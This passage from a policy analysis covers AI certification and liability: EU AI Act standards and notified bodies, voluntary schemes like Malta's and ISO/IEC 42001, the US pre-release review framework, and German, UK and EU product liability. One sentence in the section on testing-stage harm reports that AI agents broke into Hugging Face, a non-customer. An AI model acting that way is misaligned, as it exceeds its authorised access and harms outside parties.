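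CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the risk management standard was still a draft in May, when the organisations sent it to their members for comment. A cybersecurity standard reached the same stage that month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists it for publication in January 2027. According to Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, the responsible committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. The 18 include documents of little use for a conformity assessment, such as a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

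To save time, CEN and CENELEC let a draft skip the formal vote if members respond favourably to it, and the committee deals with their comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Firms can start working with the standard sooner, but early adopters may soon have to adapt to a revised version. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure that the drafting also became more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

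The missing standards could force more firms to use an outside assessor. Article 43 lets makers of high-risk biometric systems check their own systems instead of using a notified body, but only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications for the system itself. EN 18286 is not enough, because it covers how a company organises itself. Unless those standards or specifications arrive in time, every maker of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. The same gap affects product makers whose sector's law lets them avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards, because for a high-risk system those standards must now cover the AI requirements too.

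It is unclear how many notified bodies have been designated under the Act so far, although the European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to keep a public list. In October 2025, the association of medical device assessors said that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). The 2026 amendment eases this shortage for products. A body that already assesses lifts or medical devices may also assess the AI in them if national authorities have checked its relevant competence and it applies for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

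Biometrics has no such pool of existing assessors, because no earlier product law covered it. The makers most likely to need a notified body may therefore have the fewest to choose from. If few biometric systems have certificates in early 2028, it will be worth checking how long the queue for assessment was before concluding that makers chose not to apply.

### Why the Act barely touches type-approved vehicles

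Cars will not need the AI Act's conformity assessment, though some summaries of the Act say they will. The mistake is easy to make because Article 6(1) classifies certain vehicle systems as high-risk and Annex I includes the EU law on vehicle type approval. But that law is in Section B of the annex, along with the laws on aircraft, ships and railways. Among products covered by Annex I, the assessment requirement applies only to those under Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

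Under Article 2(2), only a few parts of the Act apply to high-risk systems in Section B products: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing in real conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. The requirements for high-risk systems, the maker's duties and the conformity assessment in Article 43 do not apply. The provisions on sandboxes also apply, but only once vehicle law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

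Carmakers will meet those requirements indirectly. The amending articles oblige the Commission to take the requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under vehicle law. A type-approval authority such as the KBA would then check compliance with those rules as part of the approval it already grants. The Act sets no timetable for the new rules, and Jacobs and colleagues confirm that no conformity assessment under the AI Act currently applies to vehicles. So the makers of Level 3 and Level 4 systems cannot have held back because of a second approval under the AI Act, although some may have worried about what vehicle law would later contain.

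The exclusion covers only systems that are high-risk because of their role in the vehicle, so the Act's ordinary transparency rules can still apply to a dashboard chatbot that recommends restaurants. Machinery has also been in Section B since July 2026. The Commission has to add matching AI requirements to machinery law, and they must apply by August 2028.

### Voluntary certificates

Malta was among the first countries to offer state certification for AI. According to Gonzi & Associates' *Voluntary Certification*, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, set up in November 2018, created a voluntary scheme for "innovative technology arrangements". The scheme was originally designed for blockchain software and later expanded to include AI. A certificate attests to the technology's legality, integrity, transparency, compliance and accountability.

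An applicant to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority hires a systems auditor from the authority's register. The auditor checks the software under an international standard for auditing non-financial information. The authority then reviews the people involved, the documentation and the software itself. It has registered at least five auditors, so applicants have had auditors available to hire.

It is harder to see why firms would want Malta's certification. The authority's chief executive told Camilleri Clarke, in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*, that it was not mandatory but offered "the utmost reassurance". A software company has to pay a fee and an auditor to get certified, while an uncertified competitor can legally sell the same product. The certificate doesn't replace a licence either. The Malta Employers' Association explains that the scheme excludes applications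 related to activities that the financial or gambling regulator licenses, and Malta has many digital businesses in both industries.

The evidence on uptake is indirect. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2025* describes how the authority originally focused on certification and now has a broader, more strategic role that includes a national supercomputing facility. The authority would probably have described itself differently if it had many applicants for certification. But governments also give successful agencies more to do, so only the number of certificates issued could show whether the scheme has failed.

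ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, has attracted much better-known firms. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. A private certification body audits the organisation, normally issues a three-year certificate, and checks compliance every year. Certified firms include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Anthropic.

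A large cloud company has two reasons to apply that a ten-person start-up lacks. Its business customers send long questionnaires about security and risk before they sign, and it can answer many of the questions by showing the certificate. It also already has staff who handle similar audits for information security, so *C*, the cost of applying, is low.

The total number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is uncertain and hard to interpret, because one certificate may cover a single product team and another a whole multinational. A certificate also does not certify that any particular AI system is safe or accurate. An organisation can run its reviews conscientiously and still release a model that makes bad decisions. European drafters wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, because the AI Act's requirements are more specific than those of ISO/IEC 42001, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no legal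 presumption of conformity with the Act.

Singapore chose self-testing over certification. Its AI Verify framework, launched in May 2022, combines a checklist about a company's procedures with software that tests a model for properties such as fairness and robustness. The company runs the tests itself and receives a report that it can show to customers. There is no pass mark or certificate, and the government does not guarantee that a tested system is free of risk or bias.

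More than fifty companies had tried AI Verify by June 2023, when Singapore released the software for anyone to download and set up a foundation to develop it. Nobody has been able to count its users reliably since then, because a company can run the software without telling anyone. In 2025 the foundation organised a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Companies evidently accept outside testing like this when it is cheap, confidential and impossible to fail, but it is less clear how many would agree to publish the results.

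The closest legal precedent for AI certification in Europe is Article 42 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a company have its handling of personal data certified for up to three years. The regulation has applied since May 2018, but companies had no certification scheme to apply to until May 2022, when Luxembourg's data protection authority adopted the first national one. That October, the European Data Protection Board approved Europrivacy, the first scheme valid across the EU.

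Part of the delay arose because somebody had to draft criteria, regulators had to approve them, and certification bodies had to be accredited before they could assess any firm. Certification of high-risk AI depends on a similar chain of standards, designated bodies and assessments, and no certificates can be issued if any of these is missing. A public register lists GDPR certification schemes, but it is a better guide to which schemes are available than to how many firms have used them. The EU has around 30 million businesses, and almost all of them handle personal data, so even 3,000 certificates would mean an uptake of about 0.01 per cent.

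Certified companies gain modest legal benefits. A regulator must consider certification when it decides on a fine, and a certificate can help to justify sending data outside the EU. But under the regulation, certification does not reduce a company's responsibility for complying. A company must do all the work of compliance with or without a certificate. To get one, it must also pay an assessor to confirm that work, and it may still be fined.

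| Scheme | Start | Outside check? | What the holder gains | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 2018 | registered auditor and the authority | reassurance for customers | at least five auditors; certificate total unclear |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | private certification body | easier sales to large customers | several leading AI and cloud firms; total uncertain |
| AI Verify | 2022 | none required | a test report | over 50 companies by 2023; no certificates by design |
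| GDPR certification | 2018 (first scheme 2022) | accredited body or regulator | some weight in fines, help with data transfers | total uncertain |

There has been little official evaluation of these schemes. The Commission reviews the GDPR every four years, but the review covers the whole regulation, and a count of certificates could not show whether certified firms treat data more carefully than others. Among the four schemes, the evidence of demand is clearest for ISO/IEC 42001, even though it gives firms no legal advantage under the AI Act. Certified firms seem to want it because their customers ask for it.

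### Developers of the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document their models and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

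The duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice on how to meet them. The Code was published in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By the start of August 2025, about 25 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

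Signing the Code is easier than obtaining a certificate, because no outside body examines the company first, but it also brings less legal benefit. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity. To demonstrate that it complies, a company can rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, and the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. The Commission can also consider their commitments when setting a fine, which may reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

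A developer that refuses to sign must still comply with the law, and has to prove compliance in its own way, with less certainty about what the Commission will accept. *A* is therefore low for any company that wants to sell in Europe. Signing also required little extra work from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had already published their own safety frameworks.

Meta had also published a framework, so the work of writing one can't explain its refusal to sign. It had released its leading models for anyone to download, which makes some duties harder to meet because a developer can't withdraw a model from other people's computers. But Mistral also released downloadable models and still signed. Meta may have judged the legal risk differently, or preferred a public dispute with the EU while its rivals avoided one.

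Its complaint about uncertainty had some basis. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret just one of the Code's commitments. It explains how a developer should divide up four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Signatories had accepted the commitment without this guidance. However, a developer that doesn't sign the Code still has to work out what the Act requires, and the Act is vaguer than the Code.

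The United States took a different course in June 2026, when an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, and the legal publication Lawfare reported worries at the time that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

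Events soon supported those worries. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode "chaotic" and a possible preview of how regulation would work. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary system of prior approval, as its author had predicted. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also described the result as licensing in practice.

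That description fits the framework's effect on developers' choices better than it fits its legal status. A licensing statute would state who needs a licence, what the tests are and how to appeal. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still refusing to release information in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, so developers have to guess what counts as passing.

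OpenAI said it cooperated with government reviews because it considered this the best way to reach wider access, though it did not want them to become permanent practice, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic believes government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this manner. The article also suggests that a long-running feud between Anthropic and the administration may have mattered more than the model's dangers. If so, submitting the model for review might not have protected the company.

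Lost sales alone don't explain why a developer would cooperate. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, so a company certain of a ban that long would lose fewer days of sales than if it held back a finished model for the full 30 days of review. But the review need not cause any delay if officials examine the model while the company completes its own tests. Nobody could have known on 12 June that the ban would end on 1 July, and a business customer that has built a product on a model may leave for good when the model suddenly becomes unavailable.

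Some of the cooperation had motives other than fear of a ban. In August 2024, when Washington was making no comparable threats, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test major models before release. Officials with access to classified information can find dangers that a company would miss, and their testing gives the company some defense if something later goes wrong. The 2026 framework made refusal riskier for developers that had already been willing to take part.

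High participation in the American framework is therefore weak evidence that it is well designed. Meta could refuse the European Code, read the duties that still applied to it and estimate the largest possible fine. A developer cannot estimate the consequences of refusing the American review in the same way, so it has good reason to take part even if it considers the review useless.

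## Does certification raise or lower a firm's liability?

If a developer shows an unreleased model to government officials and somebody later sues, the review would carry some weight in the developer's favour in most lawsuits but wouldn't settle the case. Approval can also make a firm's position worse. It may let the firm sell a product that takes over a task from the user, which makes the firm responsible for mistakes in that task. The approval process also produces records that a claimant can use in court. Approval clearly lowers liability only where a statute or a court gives it that effect. These effects all change *L*, the added expected liability in the rule for when a firm applies. *L* can be negative if approval protects the firm well enough.

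### Who pays for a crash in Germany?

Under Germany's *Road Traffic Act*, a car's keeper is strictly liable (liable without fault) to anyone the car injures, except only in cases of force majeure. A failure of the car's own technology normally doesn't count as force majeure, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The driver is also liable unless they can show that the crash was not their fault. Compulsory insurance covers both, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer without waiting for anyone to find out what the software did.

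Lawmakers kept this system when they legalised Level 3 and Level 4 driving, but doubled its caps. While the car is driving itself, the cap for all deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million instead of €5 million, and the cap for property damage is €2 million instead of €1 million. If claims for deaths and injuries total €16 million, the claimants can recover 62.5 per cent of their losses under the higher cap and about 31 per cent under the lower one. They can recover the rest only by proving that someone was negligent, because ordinary negligence claims have no cap.

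The caps apply to the keeper and the driver, not the carmaker, so doubling them doesn't directly increase a carmaker's liability unless it runs its own robotaxis and is their keeper.

At Level 4 there is no driver to presume at fault, and the technical supervisor is not presumed at fault either, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. An injured person seeking damages from the supervisor has to prove negligence, for instance that the supervisor approved an obviously dangerous manoeuvre. Lawmakers also made keepers strictly liable for slow driverless vehicles such as shuttles, although strict liability does not normally extend to vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h.

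Suppose a car fails to recognise a motorcycle at the end of a motorway queue and hits it. The table compares the result if the car was using a Level 2 system, if it was using a Level 3 system that had not asked the driver to take over, and if it was a Level 4 taxi.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the motorcyclist first | keeper's insurer | keeper's insurer | keeper's insurer |
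| Position of the human | driver presumed at fault, with little chance of disproving it | driver presumed at fault, but can point to correct use of the system | no driver; supervisor liable only for proven negligence |
| Insurer's case against the maker | weak if an attentive driver could have braked | stronger, because the system was driving | strongest, because there was no driver to blame |
| Cap on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries | €5 million | €10 million | €10 million |

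The motorcyclist is paid in the same way each time. In Germany, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product at any level of automation. At Level 2 it can usually blame the driver for not watching, but at Level 3 it can do so only if the driver ignored a request to take over or missed an obvious sign that something was wrong. S&P Global's statement that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above is therefore too simple, at least for Germany.

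The keeper's strict liability does not cover injuries to the person operating the car, and German law treats whoever switched on a Level 3 system as the driver. A driver who is hurt while reading emails with the system on will therefore probably have to seek compensation from the maker.

Whether the maker ends up paying for the motorcyclist's loss depends on whether the insurer can recover what it paid. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, recovery is often slow and often fails, because the insurer must prove a specific breach of duty in very complex software and has limited access to the data. Data protection law makes it less clear what insurers may see. The research service considers the division of responsibility between insurers and makers the biggest remaining challenge in German liability law for automated cars. Until it is resolved, makers benefit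 because insurers are absorbing losses that the law would in principle let them pass on.

Ordinary crashes would not cost a maker much, even if insurers recovered all their payouts from it. A driver who uses a Level 3 system for 50 hours a year over four years, at an average of 40 km/h, covers 8,000 km with it. If crashes cost 2.5 cents per kilometre, which is an invented figure, the total is €200, a small part of the €6,000 that Mercedes-Benz and BMW charged for the system. A fault shared by every car could cost far more. If one software error caused 20 serious crashes at €1 million each, and the maker had sold 5,000 systems, the cost would be €4,000 per system. The maker would weigh that cost by its probability, but it would also need to stay solvent if the error occurred.

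### The authorised entity in the UK

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to be identified in advance as responsible for each authorised vehicle. This "authorised self-driving entity", typically the carmaker or software developer, must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test for self-driving. According to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, the entity must also be of good repute and financial standing. If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution. The regulator deals with the entity instead, and can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. Misleading the regulator about safety can be a crime.

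This responsibility is owed to the regulator. Compensation falls under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which is already in force (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026). The insurer pays the victim first and may then claim from whoever was responsible, so the result for an injured motorcyclist is much the same as in Germany. The maker takes on more, because it has continuing duties and faces penalties even when nobody is hurt. In return, it can offer buyers protection from penalty points for the software's mistakes.

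No company can obtain the main authorisation yet. Permits for automated passenger services have been available in law since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. In June the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed draft safety principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise, with the aim that they be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Rules restricting marketing terms for automated vehicles start earlier, on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. They should make it harder to sell a Level 2 car as one that drives itself, and so to mislead buyers into thinking they aren't responsible for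 it.

### What changes for software on 9 December 2026

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether software was a "product" under European product liability law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question by defining software as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, so cars already on the road by then stay under the old rules.

Germany's parliament passed the necessary law in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not even sent its bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria, thinks the change matters more to small software businesses than the AI Act does. That is plausible, because any of these businesses can ship a faulty update, while few make high-risk AI systems.

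The new definition changes less for a carmaker, because a car was always a product and a claimant could already argue that its software made it defective. The new rules on evidence probably matter more. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

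Insurers should benefit too, because the Directive allows claims by anyone who has legally taken over the injured person's rights. That could remove some of the difficulty German insurers have had in recovering money from manufacturers, which would raise *L*, especially for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

The disclosures a firm makes to get approval can also hurt it. Suppose a carmaker's safety analysis for automated lane keeping lists motorcycles at the end of a queue as difficult to detect and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. A lawyer for an injured motorcyclist could use that analysis as evidence that the carmaker knew of the risk. Keepers of Level 4 vehicles must also store data about events such as unplanned lane changes and interventions by the technical supervisor.

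A company gains little by keeping poor records to avoid this. If nobody can reconstruct what the software did, the claimant can more easily argue that proof is excessively difficult. Good records can also clear the maker, for example by showing that the car spent ten seconds asking the driver to take over and the driver did nothing. A maker that sells a Level 2 system in Europe has to produce approval documents for that too. Level 3 paperwork therefore adds less exposure than the size of the file suggests.

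A maker's liability for software continues for as long as it controls that software, but a certificate describes the product only as it was on one date. Normally, a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Under the Directive, it loses that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Suppose an assessor certifies a delivery robot in January 2027 and researchers find a way to blind its camera a year later. If the maker could send out a fix but doesn't, the certificate will not help it much.

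The Directive covers only some of the harm that AI can do. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. A job applicant whom a recruitment tool unlawfully rejects has suffered none of these harms and must rely on other law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made some such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

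The Directive may also leave a gap for harm caused during testing, because a maker is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. Discussing harm before commercial release, Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have made this exemption matter in practice. In summer 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which was not a customer. Someone harmed by an unreleased model may have to prove negligence instead.

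### When is approval a defence?

Compliance with safety rules usually helps a defendant without deciding the case. Under the European Directive, a court takes the relevant safety requirements into account along with everything else about the product. Breaking a mandatory requirement counts more heavily than meeting one, because the court presumes a defect if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Compliance is a complete defence only if it caused the defect, meaning the law left the maker no safer way to build the product.

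That defence is narrow. The UN rules allow a simple lane keeping system to stop a car in its own lane. If another car then hits the stopped car, the maker can point to the system's approval, but can't claim that the law required a design that could not reach the hard shoulder.

This asymmetry makes sense because regulators write minimum standards, often before anyone knows how a new product will fail. An approval authority also tests samples for a few weeks, whereas the maker has years of data and may learn of a danger long after approval. Under the American federal vehicle safety statute, meeting a safety standard similarly does not exempt a carmaker from liability at common law. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the opposite rule would come close to letting them grant themselves immunity.

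US law does protect makers of some medical devices. Charles Riegel sued Medtronic under state law after a balloon catheter burst in his artery during a heart procedure. The catheter had received premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the US Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the federal statute on devices barred the claims.

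FDA approval of a medical device blocks only some lawsuits against its maker. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2012), state-law claims over design, manufacturing or labelling fail to the extent that they would impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Lawyers call this displacement of state law by federal law pre-emption. A patient can still sue if the maker departed from what the FDA approved, for example by using a weaker material, because then state law only repeats the federal requirement.

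Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Court had allowed a lawsuit over a pacemaker that the FDA had "cleared" as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, rather than approved. In *Riegel* the Court distinguished that case because clearance is "focused on equivalence, not safety", as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) reported. By the Court's figures, the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 hours on a clearance.

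Whether approval protects a firm from lawsuits depends as much on the wording of the statute as on the strictness of the review. Drugs, like medical devices, go through a demanding FDA review, yet in 2009 the Supreme Court let a patient sue over the labelling of an approved drug. The device statute contains a clause that displaces state requirements, and the law on prescription drugs has no equivalent. An AI developer should not expect courts to add such protection to an approval regime if legislators left it out.

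Device makers also give up some freedom in exchange for the liability protection. After premarket approval, a maker needs the FDA's permission for changes that affect safety or effectiveness. Catheter makers can tolerate this, but a company that updates its driving software every few weeks would have to slow down, get a range of future changes approved in advance, or risk selling a version that no longer matches the approved one and has lost the protection.

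### Trading certification for protection

Several American proposals would create this kind of protection for AI on purpose. The best known is California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original bill would have had the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers or their models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year. Later bills call the private bodies independent verification organisations. In a typical design, the state sets the safety outcomes and licenses the organisations, which compete to find good ways of checking that the outcomes are met.

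The attraction for designers of approval regimes is obvious. A voluntary certificate may add almost nothing to sales, but protection from lawsuits gives firms another reason to apply. If certification leaves the product's profit unchanged and reduces expected liability by *S*, applying is worthwhile when

*p* × *S* > *C* + *D*.

Suppose a developer expects to pay €1 million in claims, certification would halve that, and the developer has an 80 per cent chance of passing. The expected saving is €400,000, which justifies spending €300,000 on the application. A smaller developer with expected claims of €200,000 would save only €80,000 and would not apply at that price. Firms that cause little harm, or that claimants can rarely sue successfully, have little to gain from reduced liability. In Europe, the Commission weakened the incentive to certify when it withdrew the AI liability directive,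 because this removed some of the liability that a certificate could have reduced.

Critics object that a protected firm has less reason to take care beyond the standard. For example, a certified developer might be able to spend €1 million on another round of tests that would prevent an expected €3 million of harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would run the tests. With complete immunity, it would save nothing by running them and, leaving aside reputation and conscience, would skip them. The danger is greatest when the standard is out of date, and an AI standard might become outdated in six months.

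The usual reply is to offer a rebuttable presumption instead of immunity. The court assumes that the certified developer took reasonable care, but the claimant can produce evidence that it did not. If claimants then recover 40 per cent of what they otherwise would, the tests save the developer €1.2 million in claims, so it still runs them. It would not run tests costing €2 million, even though they would prevent more harm than they cost. A presumption therefore keeps part of the developer's incentive to test, and keeps more of it if the presumption is easier to rebut.

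Existing laws differ widely in how much they protect firms from liability for products that meet federal standards or are certified. In Texas, a manufacturer that complied with mandatory federal safety standards is presumed not liable, but a claimant can overcome that presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the regulator. The federal SAFETY Act of 2002, which covers anti-terrorism technology, protects sellers far more. If the Department of Homeland Security has certified a product, a claimant must show fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application, and proving that the product was badly designed is not enough. The Texas rule is a better model for AI because it lets claimants challenge an obsolete standard, though they could seldom do so without access to the developer's internal tests.

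Supporters can fairly answer that critics exaggerate how well ordinary liability works. Many victims never sue, and those who do may be unable to prove what went wrong inside a model. A developer also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. If certification makes careless developers reach a decent standard, that benefit may outweigh some lost effort by careful ones. This argument depends heavily on certifiers enforcing the standard, but developers choose and pay them. A developer seeking legal protection at the lowest price will prefer the most lenient certifier unless the state is willing to revoke certifiers' licences.

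A firm deciding whether to pay for certification also has to discount the promised liability protection for the chance that a later legislature will repeal it. Michigan, for example, gave drug makers almost complete immunity for FDA-approved drugs in the 1990s and repealed that immunity in 2023. Repeal is a particular worry in AI, where a single notorious accident could change political opinion.

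### Insurance tied to certification

If certified firms cause fewer claims, insurers can charge them less without any change in the law. Insurers also have a better reason than paid certifiers to check that certification reflects lower risk, because they lose money when they misjudge that risk.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched in 2025, combines certification with insurance. It publishes a standard for AI agents, has outside auditors check companies against it, and arranges insurance for those that pass. The market for such policies may grow because insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary ones. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies. A firm whose usual policy now excludes its chatbot may seek certification to get the chatbot insured.

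Where cover is easy to find, the size of the premium discount limits how far an insurer can encourage certification. If a certificate reduces a firm's expected claims from €100,000 to €80,000 a year, the insurer can afford to take about €20,000 off the premium. A discount of that size won't persuade a firm to pay €50,000 a year for audits. Insurers also need data on past losses to know whether certified firms are safer, and they have very little for AI agents. They have such data for cars, which German law requires every keeper to insure, so a proven safety benefit should eventually lower premiums.

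Safe harbours can partly weaken the monitoring that insurance encourages. An insurer monitors its customers because it pays for their mistakes. If certification shields a firm from most claims, the insurer has less to lose and less reason to look closely. The SAFETY Act deals with this by requiring sellers to carry insurance and limiting their liability to the amount of the cover, so the insurer still has money at stake. But neither the seller nor the insurer has to pay for harm above that limit.

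### Did liability keep firms away?

Liability drove two of the three American manufacturers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine out of the market in the 1980s. Claimants filed nine lawsuits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade. The remaining manufacturer estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Weak demand can't have caused the exits, since states required the vaccine for schoolchildren. Congress responded with a compensation scheme in 1986.

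In automated driving, no comparable run of lawsuits preceded the Level 3 withdrawals, and both carmakers blamed cost and demand. S&P Global lists the shift of liability among the main reasons for preferring advanced Level 2 systems, but this is an analyst's judgement about the industry, and neither company has confirmed it.

The industry also rarely mentions liability in its requests. Of the companies and associations whose positions the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages collected, only the public transport operators' association raised it, as an open question about joint projects. Firms that saw lawsuits as the main obstacle would surely have asked for protection from them.

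Carmakers' plans, like their statements, suggest that fear of liability isn't deterring them. The plans matter because carmakers might not admit to a fear of being sued, which would make customers wonder why they were afraid. Mercedes-Benz is developing a faster Level 3 system and also wants to supply corporate customers with S-Class robotaxis, which would have no driver to blame. Waymo built its business in the United States, where juries can award punitive damages, before anyone had started a regular driverless service in Germany.

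Liability may have done more to discourage buyers. The innocam.NRW study of 2022 suggested that Level 3 had been slow to arrive partly because the law did not fully release the driver from liability while the system was driving. A customer may reasonably decide not to pay €6,000 for a system that lets him look away from the road if he learns that the law will still presume him at fault after a crash. Liability then reduces *B*, the profit from the approved product, and the company sees this as weak demand. If carmakers offer the same system in the UK and Germany after 2027, the UK's immunity for the person in the driving seat could show how much this matters.

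Firms probably skip voluntary AI certificates because the certificates offer them little protection, not because they fear liability. A company that sells an uncertified chatbot is already liable for the harm it causes, and a certificate from Malta or under ISO/IEC 42001 does not shift any more responsibility from the user to the maker. The audit may, however, produce a few embarrassing documents.

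## How do cost, delay and changing rules affect the decision to apply?

Firms complain about cost, delay and unclear rules far more often than about liability. The decision rule for when a firm applies can show how much each of these matters.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm expects to earn €100 million from an approved product (*B*) and €60 million from its best alternative (*A*). Approval would add €12 million in expected liability (*L*), the application would cost €15 million (*C*), and the delay would cost another €10 million (*D*). With approval, the firm would be 100 − 12 − 60 = €28 million better off than with its alternative, before subtracting the €25 million cost of applying and waiting.

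If the firm puts its chance of approval (*p*) at 60 per cent, its expected gain is 0.6 × 28 = €16.8 million, so the firm does not apply. The table starts from this case and changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Expected gain (€ million) | *C* + *D* (€ million) | Does the firm apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.8 | 25 | no |
| chance of approval rises to 90 per cent | 25.2 | 25 | yes, just |
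| profit from the alternative falls to 30 | 34.8 | 25 | yes |
| no delay | 16.8 | 15 | yes |
| no added liability | 24.0 | 25 | no, just |
| a volume limit halves *B* to 50 | −13.2 | 25 | no |

This firm would apply if the authority answered immediately, but full legislative protection from the added liability would not be enough to make it apply. The opposite could easily be true for a firm with different figures. A government therefore needs to know which factor is deterring firms before it chooses a remedy.

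The case in the last row is the hardest to fix. Under a volume limit like the one the EU sets for driverless vehicles, the approved product would leave the firm €22 million worse off than its alternative, so neither a fee cut nor certainty of approval would persuade it to apply.

A government can also raise uptake by making the alternative less profitable, for example by restricting unapproved products. When *A* falls to €30 million, the firm applies, but its expected profit after all costs is €39.8 million, down from €60 million. That loss may be justified if the alternative was dangerous, but the extra applications would not show that approval itself had become more attractive.

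### What compliance with the AI Act costs

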